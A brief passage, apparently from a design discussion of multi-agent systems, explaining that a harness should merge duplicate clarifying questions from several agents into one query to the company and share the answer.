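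Even a few questions during the job can be disruptive, because each one interrupts somebody and may leave an agent idle until the reply comes. If A, B and C all ask which address to keep, the harness should send the company one question and give the answer to all three.
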